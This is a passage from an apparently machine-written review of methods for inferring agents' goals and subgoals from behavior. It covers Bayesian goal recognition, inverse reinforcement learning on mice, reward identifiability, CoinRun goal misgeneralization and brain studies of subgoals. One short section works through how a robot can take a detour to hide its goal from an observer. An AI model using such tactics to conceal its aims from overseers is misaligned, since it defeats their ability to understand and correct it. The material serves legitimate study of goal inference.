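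The researchers compared these ratings with four models. In the first, the alien had a fixed goal. In the second, it could change its goal after any move. In the third, the subgoal model, it could make one intermediate stop on the way to its final goal. The fourth was a rule of thumb that used only the latest move and picked whatever the alien had just moved toward as the goal.

In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged which goal the alien had "in mind" at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien travel to a single goal, up to four times, and predicted whether it would get there from a new starting point by a direct route or by one that passed through an apparent subgoal. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgments.

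| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | **0.97** | **0.95** | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | **0.96** |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb does well because most paths head fairly clearly toward one goal. It fails when people use the earlier part of the path. For example, when an alien went around a wall that had a gap in it, people thought the alien was less likely to want the goal it could have reached through the gap. That judgment depends on a route the alien didn't take, which can't be inferred from its latest move.

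The researchers designed the aliens' paths, so no actual agent was pursuing a goal along them. The correlation of 0.97 therefore shows that the model attributes goals much as people do, but not whether people attribute them correctly. The model that best fit people's judgments also varied by task, with changing goals fitting best in the first two experiments and subgoals in the third. An actor with a subgoal plans to pass through a particular place on the way, whereas an actor who changes goals midway never planned to pass through the place where the change happened.

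Baker and colleagues point out that an observer can explain any path with enough subgoals, by placing one at every turn. They give the example of a person who usually walks straight home from work. A single odd turn could be an errand or could mean nothing, but an errand becomes more likely if the person makes the same detour at the same time every week. The best evidence for a subgoal is that the person passes through the same place from several starting points, even when it takes them far out of their way. People's inferences in the third experiment followed this pattern. They were more likely to infer a subgoal when the detour was longer and when routes from different starting points went through the same square, and they mostly didn't infer one when the path bent to get around a wall.

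This is a much better test than a boundary in a single trajectory, but it only works when a subgoal requires a detour, so it misses any subgoal already on the agent's shortest route.

### Segmenting by purpose

Ramírez and Geffner needed a list of goals, but inverse reinforcement learning needs only a description of the states an agent can be in. It looks for a reward function under which the agent's behavior would make sense. The methods below assume that in state s the agent takes action a with probability proportional to e^Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) is the reward it can expect from then on. They adjust the rewards until the recorded actions become probable. Many reward functions can fit the same behavior equally well, so each method needs further assumptions to choose one.

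Early versions assumed one reward function for the whole recording, which doesn't suit an animal that drinks and then goes home to rest. Newer versions let the reward change, and the points where it changes divide the recording into segments. These segments can differ a lot from those of a model that classifies movements. A mouse makes much the same movements when it runs to water as when it runs home, perhaps along the same corridor, but its destination is different. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models of movement suit units of a few seconds, such as grooming or sniffing, but may not suit the longer stretches in which an animal pursues a goal.

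Four of these methods use the same recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Two groups of ten mice explored it for seven hours. One group was short of water and could drink from a port at the end of one passage at most once every 90 seconds. The other group had free access to water beforehand, and its labyrinth had no port.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, published in 2022, describe the reward in each place s at time t as a blend:

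rₜ(s) = α₁(t) · u₁(s) + α₂(t) · u₂(s) + …

Each u is a "goal map" that gives every place in the labyrinth a fixed value, and each α is a weight that changes gradually. For the thirsty mice, the method found two maps, one with high reward at the water port and the other at the entrance, which led to the home cage. In this model, a mouse can want both at once, and one goal never replaces the other at a single moment, so any boundary has to come from the observer.

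Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, instead model the agent as having a fixed set of "intentions", each with its own reward function. Only one is active at a time, and the probability of the next one depends only on the current one. This is the hidden Markov model of the previous section with reward functions in place of policies. They chose the number of intentions using a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, which was best with two intentions for both groups. They called the thirsty group's intentions "thirsty" and "tired", and the other group's "exploring" and "tired". The data don't fully support these names, because "tired" refers to a tendency to return to the entrance and stay there, which a mouse might also do because it was hungry or frightened.

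Their method, HIQL, predicted held-out trajectories better than the gradual blend did, and they conclude that a mouse's intentions change in steps. But the two methods also solve for the rewards differently. In a simulated grid, HIQL did better even when both methods had a single intention and so could not switch, which Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues attribute to its more accurate solver. Adding intentions in the labyrinth did help HIQL much more than it helped the blend, which gives some support for steps. A fair test would use the same solver for both. Blends also remain in use. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes mice in a maze through components whose weights vary over time, and derives a changing reward from the weights.

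SWIRL, the method of Ke and colleagues, keeps the discrete switches and adds memory. The chance of a switch depends on where the mouse is, so a mouse that has just drunk and is still near the port will probably turn to something else, while one that has been away for some time may be thirsty again. The reward can also depend on the last few places the mouse visited, so a model can represent exploration as a preference for places the mouse hasn't just been. SWIRL's main results on the labyrinth use three modes: water, home and exploration.

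The number of intentions an observer infers is partly a matter of choice. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues see this as an advantage because researchers can pick the level of detail that interests them. They studied nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct spout changed from time to time. Two and three intentions were both reasonable by their score, and they chose three because it made more biological sense. The mice chose correctly 86% of the time under the intention they named "exploitation", 64% under "disengaged" and 56% under "exploration". If they had chosen two intentions, the same behavior would have been segmented differently.

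### Does better prediction show that goals switch?

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) make the most ambitious claim in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, suggesting that discrete goal switching is present in both biological and artificial agents. Their method, PRISM, replaces the fixed rules for switching with a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step and gives a probability for each intention. On 238 labyrinth trajectories of 500 steps each, PRISM with three intentions gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52%, against 48% for SWIRL (held-out log-likelihoods of −0.65 and −0.73 per step). With four intentions, PRISM divided recordings of a robot arm handling objects into phases that they named approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle.

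The robot example can't support the second half of that claim, because people were operating the robot by remote control and any change of goals would have been theirs.

For the mice, the difficulty is that PRISM returns as many reward functions as the researchers ask for. The held-out log-likelihood does not pick out a number either, because it kept rising as far as they tested:

| Intentions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
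|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Robot arm | −2.52 | −1.81 | −1.43 | −1.17 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three goals for the labyrinth because its task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, and because adding more goals brought smaller gains. They chose four for the robot because with more, the segments became too short to interpret. These are sensible ways to get a readable description, but they don't measure how many goals the agent had.

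The score itself is also flawed, because in the labyrinth the network that assigns the intentions receives the mouse's current move as well as its position. If an agent chose left or right at every junction by flipping a coin, no forecast could do better than giving each move a probability of 50%. But a model with one intention that goes left 90% of the time and another that goes right 90% of the time could give every move a probability of 90%, by assigning the matching intention after receiving the move. PRISM's labyrinth version limits this effect by penalizing rapid switching, but the robot version has no such penalty. PRISM's lead over SWIRL may therefore be partly due to the extra information, and even predictive correspondence is in doubt because the scores aren't based purely on forecasts made before each move.

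Sheng and colleagues did run one test of PRISM on a simulated agent that really switched intentions. The agent tried to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid but became more likely to give up and return each time it hit a barrier. The researchers set the number of intentions to two. PRISM's estimate of the current intention followed the agent's hidden count of barriers and changed sharply after repeated hits, and PRISM predicted held-out moves better than the other methods tested. Its advantage in recovering the rewards was less clear. On the main error measure, PRISM did better than a model with just one reward function on the policy of giving up (5.60 against 6.74) but worse on the policy of reaching the corner (2.40 against 2.06). The test shows that PRISM can detect switching where it exists, but not what it returns for an agent that never switches.

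A researcher could easily simulate a mouse with one unchanging objective that values both water and rest, put it in the same labyrinth as the real mice, and fit PRISM to its trajectories. The port gives water only once every 90 seconds, so this mouse would have good reason to leave after drinking and come back later. If PRISM also divided its behavior into "water" and "home" segments, finding those segments in real mice would be weak evidence that their goals switch.

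Changing the animals' needs would help more. If the "water" segments reflect thirst, letting a mouse drink its fill before it enters should make them rarer, even with the port still in place. The two existing groups don't provide this comparison, because the mice that weren't thirsty also had no port to visit. Brain recordings could show whether activity changes when the model infers a switch, as some recordings of mice in other tasks suggest it might. If stimulating that activity sent a mouse toward the water when the model inferred that it was heading home, that would be evidence of causal correspondence.

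### Missing goals and misleading paths

A goal recognizer can only choose from the goals on its list. Suppose the robot on the open floor steps east, toward a window that isn't on the observer's list. The step is a detour of two moves for both the charger and the printer, so each gets a likelihood of 0.12, which rescaling turns into a probability of 50%. The low likelihoods indicate that neither goal fits well, but the final probabilities don't show this, and an observer who noticed it still wouldn't learn about the window. The error would be worse if the robot stepped north on its way to some unlisted place, because the observer would then be 88% sure that the goal was the charger. The observer could make the same mistake with a robot that moves at random and has no goal.

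Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't need a list of candidate goals, but it can still only infer goals that its description of the environment can express. For example, the goal maps of Ashwood and colleagues assign a value to each place. They can represent "get to the water port" but not "keep away from the other mouse", because the other mouse's position isn't part of the state.

An actor can also exploit how an observer reasons to hide its goal. Suppose a robot wants to reach a charger four squares north and four squares east of it, and there is a printer four squares north and four squares west. The robot can take a shortest route to the charger by going north four times and then east four times. During the first four moves, the observer has no reason to think either goal is more likely, so the robot hides its goal for half the journey without taking a longer route.

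The robot can hide its goal better by making two extra moves. If it first steps west, the observer gives the printer a probability of 0.81, with β = 1 and equal priors. The robot then goes north four times, and the probability stays at 0.81 because every move is still on a shortest route to the printer. After the robot's first move east, the two goals are equally likely, and the observer favors the charger only after the second, which is the seventh move of ten. The planner computes every route length correctly, but the observer is misled because it assumes the robot cares only about reaching its goal in as few moves as possible.

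The same calculation can help an actor make its goal clearer. If the robot steps east first, the observer immediately gives the charger a probability of 0.81, and the route is no longer than before. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström develop a way to find such plans, for instance for robots that work alongside people.

An observer who suspects deception can add it to the list, with one entry for an honest trip to the printer and another for a trip to the charger that starts toward the printer to mislead the observer. Both entries predict the same moves until the robot turns east, so until then the observer can choose between them only by using its prior beliefs about how likely this robot is to deceive.

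## Can behavior alone show which subgoals an agent has?

An observer can tell the honest trip from the deceptive one once the robot turns east. But some explanations of an agent's behavior predict the same moves with the same probabilities, so watching longer can't distinguish them. For this reason, behavior may not show whether an agent uses options. It can still rule out many explanations, especially when the observer can rearrange the agent's surroundings.

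### An agent without options can copy one that has them

Sutton and colleagues pointed out that an agent with options has a flat policy, a rule for each single action that depends on the history. The rule can be written out. Let fₜ(o) be the probability that the agent is following option o at time t, given every state and action up to its arrival in state sₜ. The probability that it takes action a is then

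μ(a | history) = Σₒ fₜ(o) · π_act(a | sₜ, o)

Once the agent has acted, Bayes' rule updates the probability of each option:

gₜ(o) = fₜ(o) · π_act(aₜ | sₜ, o) / μ(aₜ | history)

The next state adds nothing to this, because the environment responds to the action and not to the option behind it. In the new state the agent either keeps its option or stops and chooses again, so

fₜ₊₁(o′) = gₜ(o′) · [1 − π_stop(sₜ₊₁, o′)] + π_choose(o′ | sₜ₊₁) · Σₒ gₜ(o) · π_stop(sₜ₊₁, o)

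where π_stop is the probability of stopping. Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, use nearly the same recursion to fit options to recordings.

A second agent could have no options and take each action with probability μ. Multiplying these probabilities by those of the environment's responses along a trajectory gives exactly the probability that the agent with options produces that trajectory.

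Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two options and keeps the one it chose. One option moves right 90% of the time and the other 20% of the time. A second agent has no options. Its first move is right with probability 0.55, and its second is right with probability 0.77 if the first was right and 0.28 if the first was left. Both agents begin with two moves to the right 42.5% of the time, and every longer sequence also has the same probability under both.

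The environment's probabilities don't appear in μ, so the two agents behave the same way in every environment that has the same states and actions. Changing the maze's layout therefore won't distinguish them.

### What a dependence on history proves

To copy the behavior of an agent with options, an agent without them has to keep a tally of its moves, while the agent with options only has to remember which option it picked. Both must store information about the past, and an observer can establish that much from behavior. Suppose a robot at a junction turns left when it came from the north room and right when it came from the south, and it senses exactly the same things both times. No rule based only on its current observation could produce both turns, so the robot must have a memory, whatever its goals are.

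This inference depends on what the agent can sense. A robot that leaves tracks can use them to tell where it has been. In the grid with the key and the door, an agent goes to the key when its hands are empty and to the door when it is holding the key. Whether it holds the key is part of the current state, so an agent that can sense this needs no memory to switch from the key to the door. An agent that does have a memory may store something other than a subgoal, such as the memorizer's step count, which also carries information about the past.

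An observer who already knows that the agent has options can learn a lot more. Zhang and Paschalidis proved that under certain conditions, fitted options end up close to the true ones. After n rounds of fitting, with high probability,

error ≤ κⁿ · (initial error) + Δ / (1 − κ)

Here κ, a number below 1, measures how much each round shrinks the error, and Δ is an allowance for limited data that can be arbitrarily small if the recording is long enough.

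The conditions are demanding. The expert must actually choose its actions through options, and the observer must know how many options there are and the mathematical form of their policies. Every choice must have a nonzero probability. At each step, an option that should have continued must also have a small, known chance of being replaced by a random one, an assumption Zhang and Paschalidis added to make the proof manageable. The fit must start near the true parameters, and κ must be below 1, which is hard to check in practice.

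They couldn't verify it even in their own example, an agent on a row of four squares with one option for heading to each end. Longer recordings gave better results. The average error fell quickly at first but rose slightly after about 300 rounds, because some of the fits had settled on bad solutions.

The guarantee is compatible with the existence of a perfect copy. The algorithm would return the same options for the copy, so the theorem helps establish which options an agent has, but not whether it has any.

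### Goals and rewards that fit equally well

An agent might fetch a key because it values having the key, or only because it needs the key for something else. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that some differences of this kind can't show in optimal behavior. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward R with

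R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s. Exactly the same policies are optimal under both rewards, because the additions cancel. Whatever potential the agent gains on entering a state, it gives back on leaving. If the potential is zero at the end, all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every route.

In the grid, let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0.5 while the agent holds the key and zero otherwise, including at the exit. The agent now receives 0.45 for picking up the key, loses 0.05 for each further step with it, and gets 0.5 at the exit instead of 1. Discounted to the start of the twelve-move route, these changes are +0.328, −0.171 and −0.157, which add up to zero. An agent that maximizes the new reward function will therefore do the same thing in every layout as one that maximizes the original, even though only the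 new one rewards picking up the key. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve optimal behavior in every environment.

Watching the agent learn may not reveal its subgoals either. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives the extra rewards with one that doesn't, but whose initial value estimates include the potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behavior is indistinguishable. A learner rewarded for having the key can therefore behave just like one that only starts with a higher estimate of the value of having it.

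In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much unlimited data of various kinds would still leave unknown about an agent's reward. Perfect behavior shows only which action is best in each state, not by how much. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. If it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to a formula the observer knows, its policy determines the reward except for the potential and the way reward is divided among outcomes. The observer can shift reward among the possible outcomes of an action as long as the average stays the same, and can give any reward to outcomes that never happen.

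Both freedoms matter when the environment changes, though not to someone who only wants a policy that works in the same environment. While the door is locked, the agent can't walk through it without the key, so recordings of its behavior don't limit the reward an observer may assign to doing so. If someone removes the lock, the inferred reward could predict either that the agent will walk straight through or that it will avoid the doorway. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one. Their result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action, and simpler kinds of reward function leave less ambiguity.

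#### Bad planning or a different goal?

All of this assumes that the observer knows how well the agent plans. If a robot takes a long route past a window, it may want to pass the window, or it may be bad at finding short routes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p that turns rewards into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

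Behavior alone cannot show which subgoals an agent has without further assumptions, because every reward function fits every policy when paired with a suitable planner. For example, a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy π is consistent with any reward. A planner that maximizes immediate reward also produces π if the reward function gives a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes. Even an agent that walks to the exit could want to avoid it but plan as badly as possible.

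Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify an agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The silly pairs come close to this limit because each consists of π plus a few lines of code. Reversing an agent's goals also adds only a few lines, which flip the sign of the reward and have the planner flip it back before it starts.

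They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify the agent's biases in detail. The whole argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

Unlike the other ambiguities, this one doesn't necessarily shrink when observers see the agent in more environments. But it arises when observers make no assumptions, and they usually make some. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions that didn't come from observation. An engineer may also know something about a machine's planner from its code or training, which can resolve the ambiguity with evidence beyond behavior.

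### Predicting the agent somewhere new

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what an agent's behavior reveals about the choices it would make in new conditions. They assumed that the agent acts on a model of the world, that the model is accurate under the conditions observed so far, and that the agent always does what its model predicts will turn out best.

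In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The system knows exactly how well each treatment works in ordinary patients. The hospital then gives everyone a drug that sets their blood pressure to a value that 40% of patients already had. The table shows their calculation.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
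| Success rate observed so far | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, according to one model | 20% | **80%** |
| With the drug, according to another model | **80%** | 40% |
| With the drug, range over all models that fit | 20–80% | 40–100% |

Both models fit everything observed so far, but a system that holds one will now choose B and a system that holds the other will choose A. The ranges in the last row come from the 60% of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. No data limit how these patients will respond, so the treatment could fail in all of them or work in all of them.

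An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. Here the ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either. Bellot and colleagues proved that this kind of test is exact, meaning that whenever it fails to rule out a choice, there are two models that fit the data but disagree about which choice is better. If 90% of patients already had the fixed blood pressure, each range would be only 10 points wide, and the observer would have a much better chance of ruling one out. Observations from several environments also narrow the ranges. But if the observer knows only that conditions have changed in some unspecified way, they can't rule out any choice.

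The example also assumes that the observer has recorded what the agent is trying to maximize. If the agent is pursuing a proxy instead, and the observer can assume nothing about how the proxy relates to the recorded outcome, then past behavior places no limit on what the agent will do under the new conditions. If the recorded outcome is the goal, B could be at most 40 points worse than A, measured by the agent's goal. Assuming only that the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases with a good recorded outcome still limits the difference, but more loosely, to 64 points.

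#### Choosing the environments

An experimenter can change the conditions instead of waiting for them to change. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x, sometimes passing through another square, y. Only x may be rewarding, or y may be slightly rewarding too, so that the agent goes through it whenever that doesn't make the route longer. The agent's behavior in the original maze fits both explanations. After the experimenter moves some walls, the agent goes out of its way to visit y. In another layout, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, it goes to y instead of x, which gives an idea of how rewarding each square is.

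An experimenter with complete control over what each action does can find the whole reward function quickly. The experimenter first pairs up the squares in a knockout tournament and lets the agent either stay or move to the partner square, so each choice shows which of the two is worth more. After finding the best and worst squares, the experimenter lets the agent choose, at every other square, between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent gives the value of staying. In a grid of 100 squares, about 20 experiments would determine every square's reward to within 1% of the range from worst to best. The unit and zero point remain arbitrary, as they do for temperature.

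Real experimenters have less control. In simulated ten-by-ten mazes where the experimenter could only place walls, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The best of 1,300 attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze had an error of more than 5 for at least one square. Amin and Singh therefore recommend using a series of mazes, each chosen to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends this idea by using several tasks to infer rewards that also apply to new tasks.

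This is about as good as inference from behavior gets, but it rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that reward depends only on the square the agent is in. If rewards can also depend on where the agent came from, the ambiguity that Ng and colleagues described returns, and testing the agent in more mazes can't remove it. The second is that the agent behaves optimally in every maze. Two optimal agents with the same reward function behave alike, apart from how they break ties, even if only one of them uses subgoals. An experimenter could therefore learn such an agent's full reward function without learning anything about its subgoals.

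### Why a world model is not a set of subgoals

Competence at many different tasks does reveal something about what an agent knows. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as part of its input. The goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the tree, then the lake, then the hut", or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, then the agent's policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

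√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 with a perfect agent that can handle sequences of 51 steps, and at most 0.05 with one that can handle 201.

The proof uses either-or goals to estimate probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a sticky door opens when pushed. The observer can ask the agent to make the door open either at most k times or more than k times in 50 pushes, with a different first move for each option. A competent agent will choose the likelier option, so the value of k at which its choice switches indicates how often the door opens.

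The method also worked in a simulation with 20 states and five actions, although the trained agents failed completely at some goals. As the agents learned to handle longer sequences, the average error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts. An agent can be perfect at one-step goals and still have a policy that contains no information about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to settings where the agent can't observe everything.

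A world model in this sense gives the probability of each outcome of each action. It includes that the door opens for someone with a key, but not whether the agent is trying to get the key. The steps in "the tree, then the lake, then the hut" are subgoals in ordinary language, but the observer supplied them. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows the model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. The route planner and the subgoal agent in the grid could have the same accurate map and still choose their moves in different ways.

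### Testing the three agents

Those three agents make a useful test case because they all made the same twelve moves. The easiest test is to move the key before they start. The memorizer repeats those twelve moves and gets stuck, while the other two find the key and reach the exit.

To tell the subgoal agent from the route planner, the experimenter needs a layout in which the subgoal leads to a worse route. Suppose there are two keys. The near key is three steps from the start and nine from the door, and the far key is five steps from the start and four from the door. The subgoal agent, whose memory entry amounts to "get the nearest key", takes the near key and reaches the door in 12 moves. The route planner compares whole routes, takes the far key, and reaches the door in 9.

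This is evidence for the subgoal, because the agent has made the kind of mistake that the subgoal predicts, but it isn't conclusive. Suppose a perfect planner gets a reward of 1 for picking up its first key and another 1 for reaching the exit, three steps beyond the door. With γ = 0.9, the route by the near key is worth 0.81 + 0.23 = 1.04, and the route by the far key is worth 0.66 + 0.31 = 0.97. This planner also takes the near key, though it has no subgoal and is making no mistake. An experimenter could test for such a planner by adding a key on a path that leads nowhere useful, but another reward function or planning flaw could also explain that result.

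A subgoal agent is harder to detect if it chooses as its subgoal the key with the fewest total steps from start to key to door, rather than the nearest key. It would then always take the same key as the route planner.

| Test | Memorizer | Nearest-key agent | Lowest-total agent | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grid | 12 moves | 12 moves | 12 moves | 12 moves |
| Key moved before the start | Gets stuck | Reaches exit | Reaches exit | Reaches exit |
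| Near key and far key | Gets stuck | Near key | Far key | Far key |
| Key moved after the start | Gets stuck | Changes course | Changes course | Gets stuck |

The lowest-total agent and the planner behave differently in the last row only because the planner stops looking at the map once it has set off. A planner that compared all the routes again before each move would change course too. If it also broke ties the same way, it would behave exactly like the lowest-total agent in every layout.

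The remaining differences are in how the two agents work, which might affect their timing and errors. An agent that works out its path to the door only after getting the key may pause there, whereas a planner that stores its route computes all of it at the start. If the memory entry for the subgoal is corrupted, the first agent could take an efficient route to the wrong place, while a fault in the planner's stored list of moves would more likely spoil a single step. An observer can record pauses and errors, but interpreting them requires assumptions about how each kind of agent computes.

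### Making coffee without schemas

Psychologists have argued over this kind of error in people. The traditional view is that everyday routines depend on *schemas*, stored units such as "add sugar" that belong to larger units such as "make coffee". In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) tested whether such units are necessary. They trained a recurrent neural network with no built-in schemas or goals to make simulated coffee and tea one action at a time. At each step, the network received a description of the object it was looking at and the object it was holding.

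The network learned both routines, which shared a way of adding sugar. When Botvinick and Plaut added a little random noise to its internal activity, it made slips like those of a distracted person, such as putting cream in the tea. More noise produced disorganized behavior similar to that of some patients with brain damage. A segmentation method would easily find "add sugar" in the network's behavior, although the designers built no such unit into the network.

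Cooper and Shallice, who had built a model with explicit schemas and goals, replied in *Hierarchical Schemas and Goals in the Control of Sequential Behavior* (2006). They used their own simulations to argue that the network depended too much on the particular sequences in its training. A person who finds the sugar bowl empty will look for a packet, because both serve the same purpose. Cooper and Shallice held that adequately explaining this flexibility requires explicitly represented goals that influence behavior. Botvinick and Plaut answered the same year that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken details of one network for limits of the whole approach.

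The coffee network is good evidence that behavior can look hierarchical without a designed hierarchy. It is weaker evidence that the network had no schemas, since a network can learn structure that nobody built in. Botvinick and Plaut found that its internal activity while adding sugar was similar but not identical for coffee and tea, as if the step had a shared core that varied with the task. Whether that counts as a schema depends on how the network works internally and can't be determined from its behavior.

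### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. The agents became good at reaching it, and an observer would have said that the coin was their goal. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, even though they could still play the game well.

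Another of their games is even more similar to the grid. An agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were many chests and few keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In new levels with many keys and few chests, the agent collected far more keys than it could use. Collecting keys had been a useful step toward the reward, and the agent kept doing it even when extra keys were no longer useful.

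Changes to training can reduce these failures. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only about 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), Armstrong and colleagues reported that a different training method could get an agent to pursue the coin without new reward information from the changed levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that agents were less prone to such errors when their training concentrated on levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible score.

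Moving the coin showed that the original agents were not pursuing it, but it is harder to say what they were pursuing instead. "Get to the end of the level" and "keep moving right" predict the same behavior in every ordinary level, and an agent could keep moving right without representing any outcome.

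## Do human brains register the subgoals that hierarchical models assign?

An agent with a subgoal and one that replans its whole route can make the same moves in every layout, so researchers have to look at what happens inside them to tell them apart. In people, they can do this with brain recordings. If someone is pursuing a subgoal, their brain should react when the subgoal moves closer or farther away, even if the final goal is no nearer.

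### The courier task

In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011) designed a task to separate the distance to a subgoal from the total distance to the goal. Participants used a joystick to steer a truck to a package and then to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it. The package positions that keep the total trip the same length form an ellipse with the truck and the house at its foci, so a jump along the ellipse can change the distance to the package without changing the length of the whole delivery.

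In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent computes a *reward prediction error* when its prospects of reward turn out better or worse than it expected. An agent learning an option needs a second signal, the *pseudo-reward prediction error*. It gives itself an internal *pseudo-reward* for reaching the subgoal, and computes this error when its prospects of getting there differ from what it expected. In the researchers' model, the delivery brings a reward of 1, the package brings a pseudo-reward of 1, and each step of distance multiplies the value by 0.9, so being d steps away is worth 0.9^d. A normal step toward the package causes no error, but a jump causes one because it changes the value at once.

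Suppose the package is 6 steps away and the whole trip takes 12.

| Where the package jumps | Steps to package | Steps in total | Reward error | Pseudo-reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distance from truck, on the ellipse | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Closer, on the ellipse | 3 | 12 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Farther, on the ellipse | 9 | 12 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Same distance from truck, nearer the house | 6 | 9 | +0.10 | 0 |

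The first experiment used EEG, which records voltages at the scalp. Nine people made about 190 deliveries each. In a third of the deliveries the package jumped farther away along the ellipse, in a third it jumped to another point at the same distance, and in the rest it did not move. Between 200 and 600 milliseconds after a jump, the voltage at the top of the head was more negative if the package had moved farther away. The response looked like one that usually follows disappointing feedback, although it peaked later.

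Thirty other people did the task in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to brain activity. This time, the jumps that took the package farther away varied in size. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the size of the predicted error, even after the researchers accounted for how far the package had moved on the screen. In another experiment, with 14 people, the package jumped closer instead. The researchers found a response in the right nucleus accumbens, a structure that often responds to unexpectedly good outcomes, but not in the left one.

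If people enjoy picking up the package for its own sake, ordinary reward prediction errors would explain the results. To test this, the researchers asked 22 people to choose between two packages that differed in their distance from the truck and in the total length of the trip. Total length strongly affected their choices (an average coefficient of −7.6), while distance to the package had almost no effect (−0.16). This is essentially the test with the near key and the far key, and people chose as the route planner did. An extra reward of the kind Ng and colleagues described, which the agent later gives back, would not explain the results either, because with accurate value estimates it leaves every prediction error unchanged.

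Participants' choices alone would have suggested that they had no subgoal. Their brain responses distinguish them from a planner that considers only the whole trip, which makes the courier task the best evidence in this section. But participants had instructions to fetch the package first, so the experiment tests how the brain responds to an assigned subgoal and provides little evidence about which subgoals people would choose for themselves.

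### Later experiments disagree about the signal

In a follow-up study, *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues scanned 30 people while the package jumped closer. Activity rose in the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the region from the first study, just as it had when the package jumped farther away. The region therefore seems to register that the distance to the subgoal has changed, but not whether it grew or shrank. An agent that learned from this signal alone would reinforce moves away from the package as readily as moves toward it. The researchers suggest that the signal may instead regulate how much the brain learns from an event.

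The 14-person experiment found a response in the nucleus accumbens, but the follow-up did not. It is also unclear how independent the two experiments are, because the papers give the same age range, number of men and scanning times for groups of different sizes. As the follow-up acknowledges, using an ellipse to fix the total distance also means that a package closer to the truck is farther from the house. The brain might therefore be tracking the second leg of the trip.

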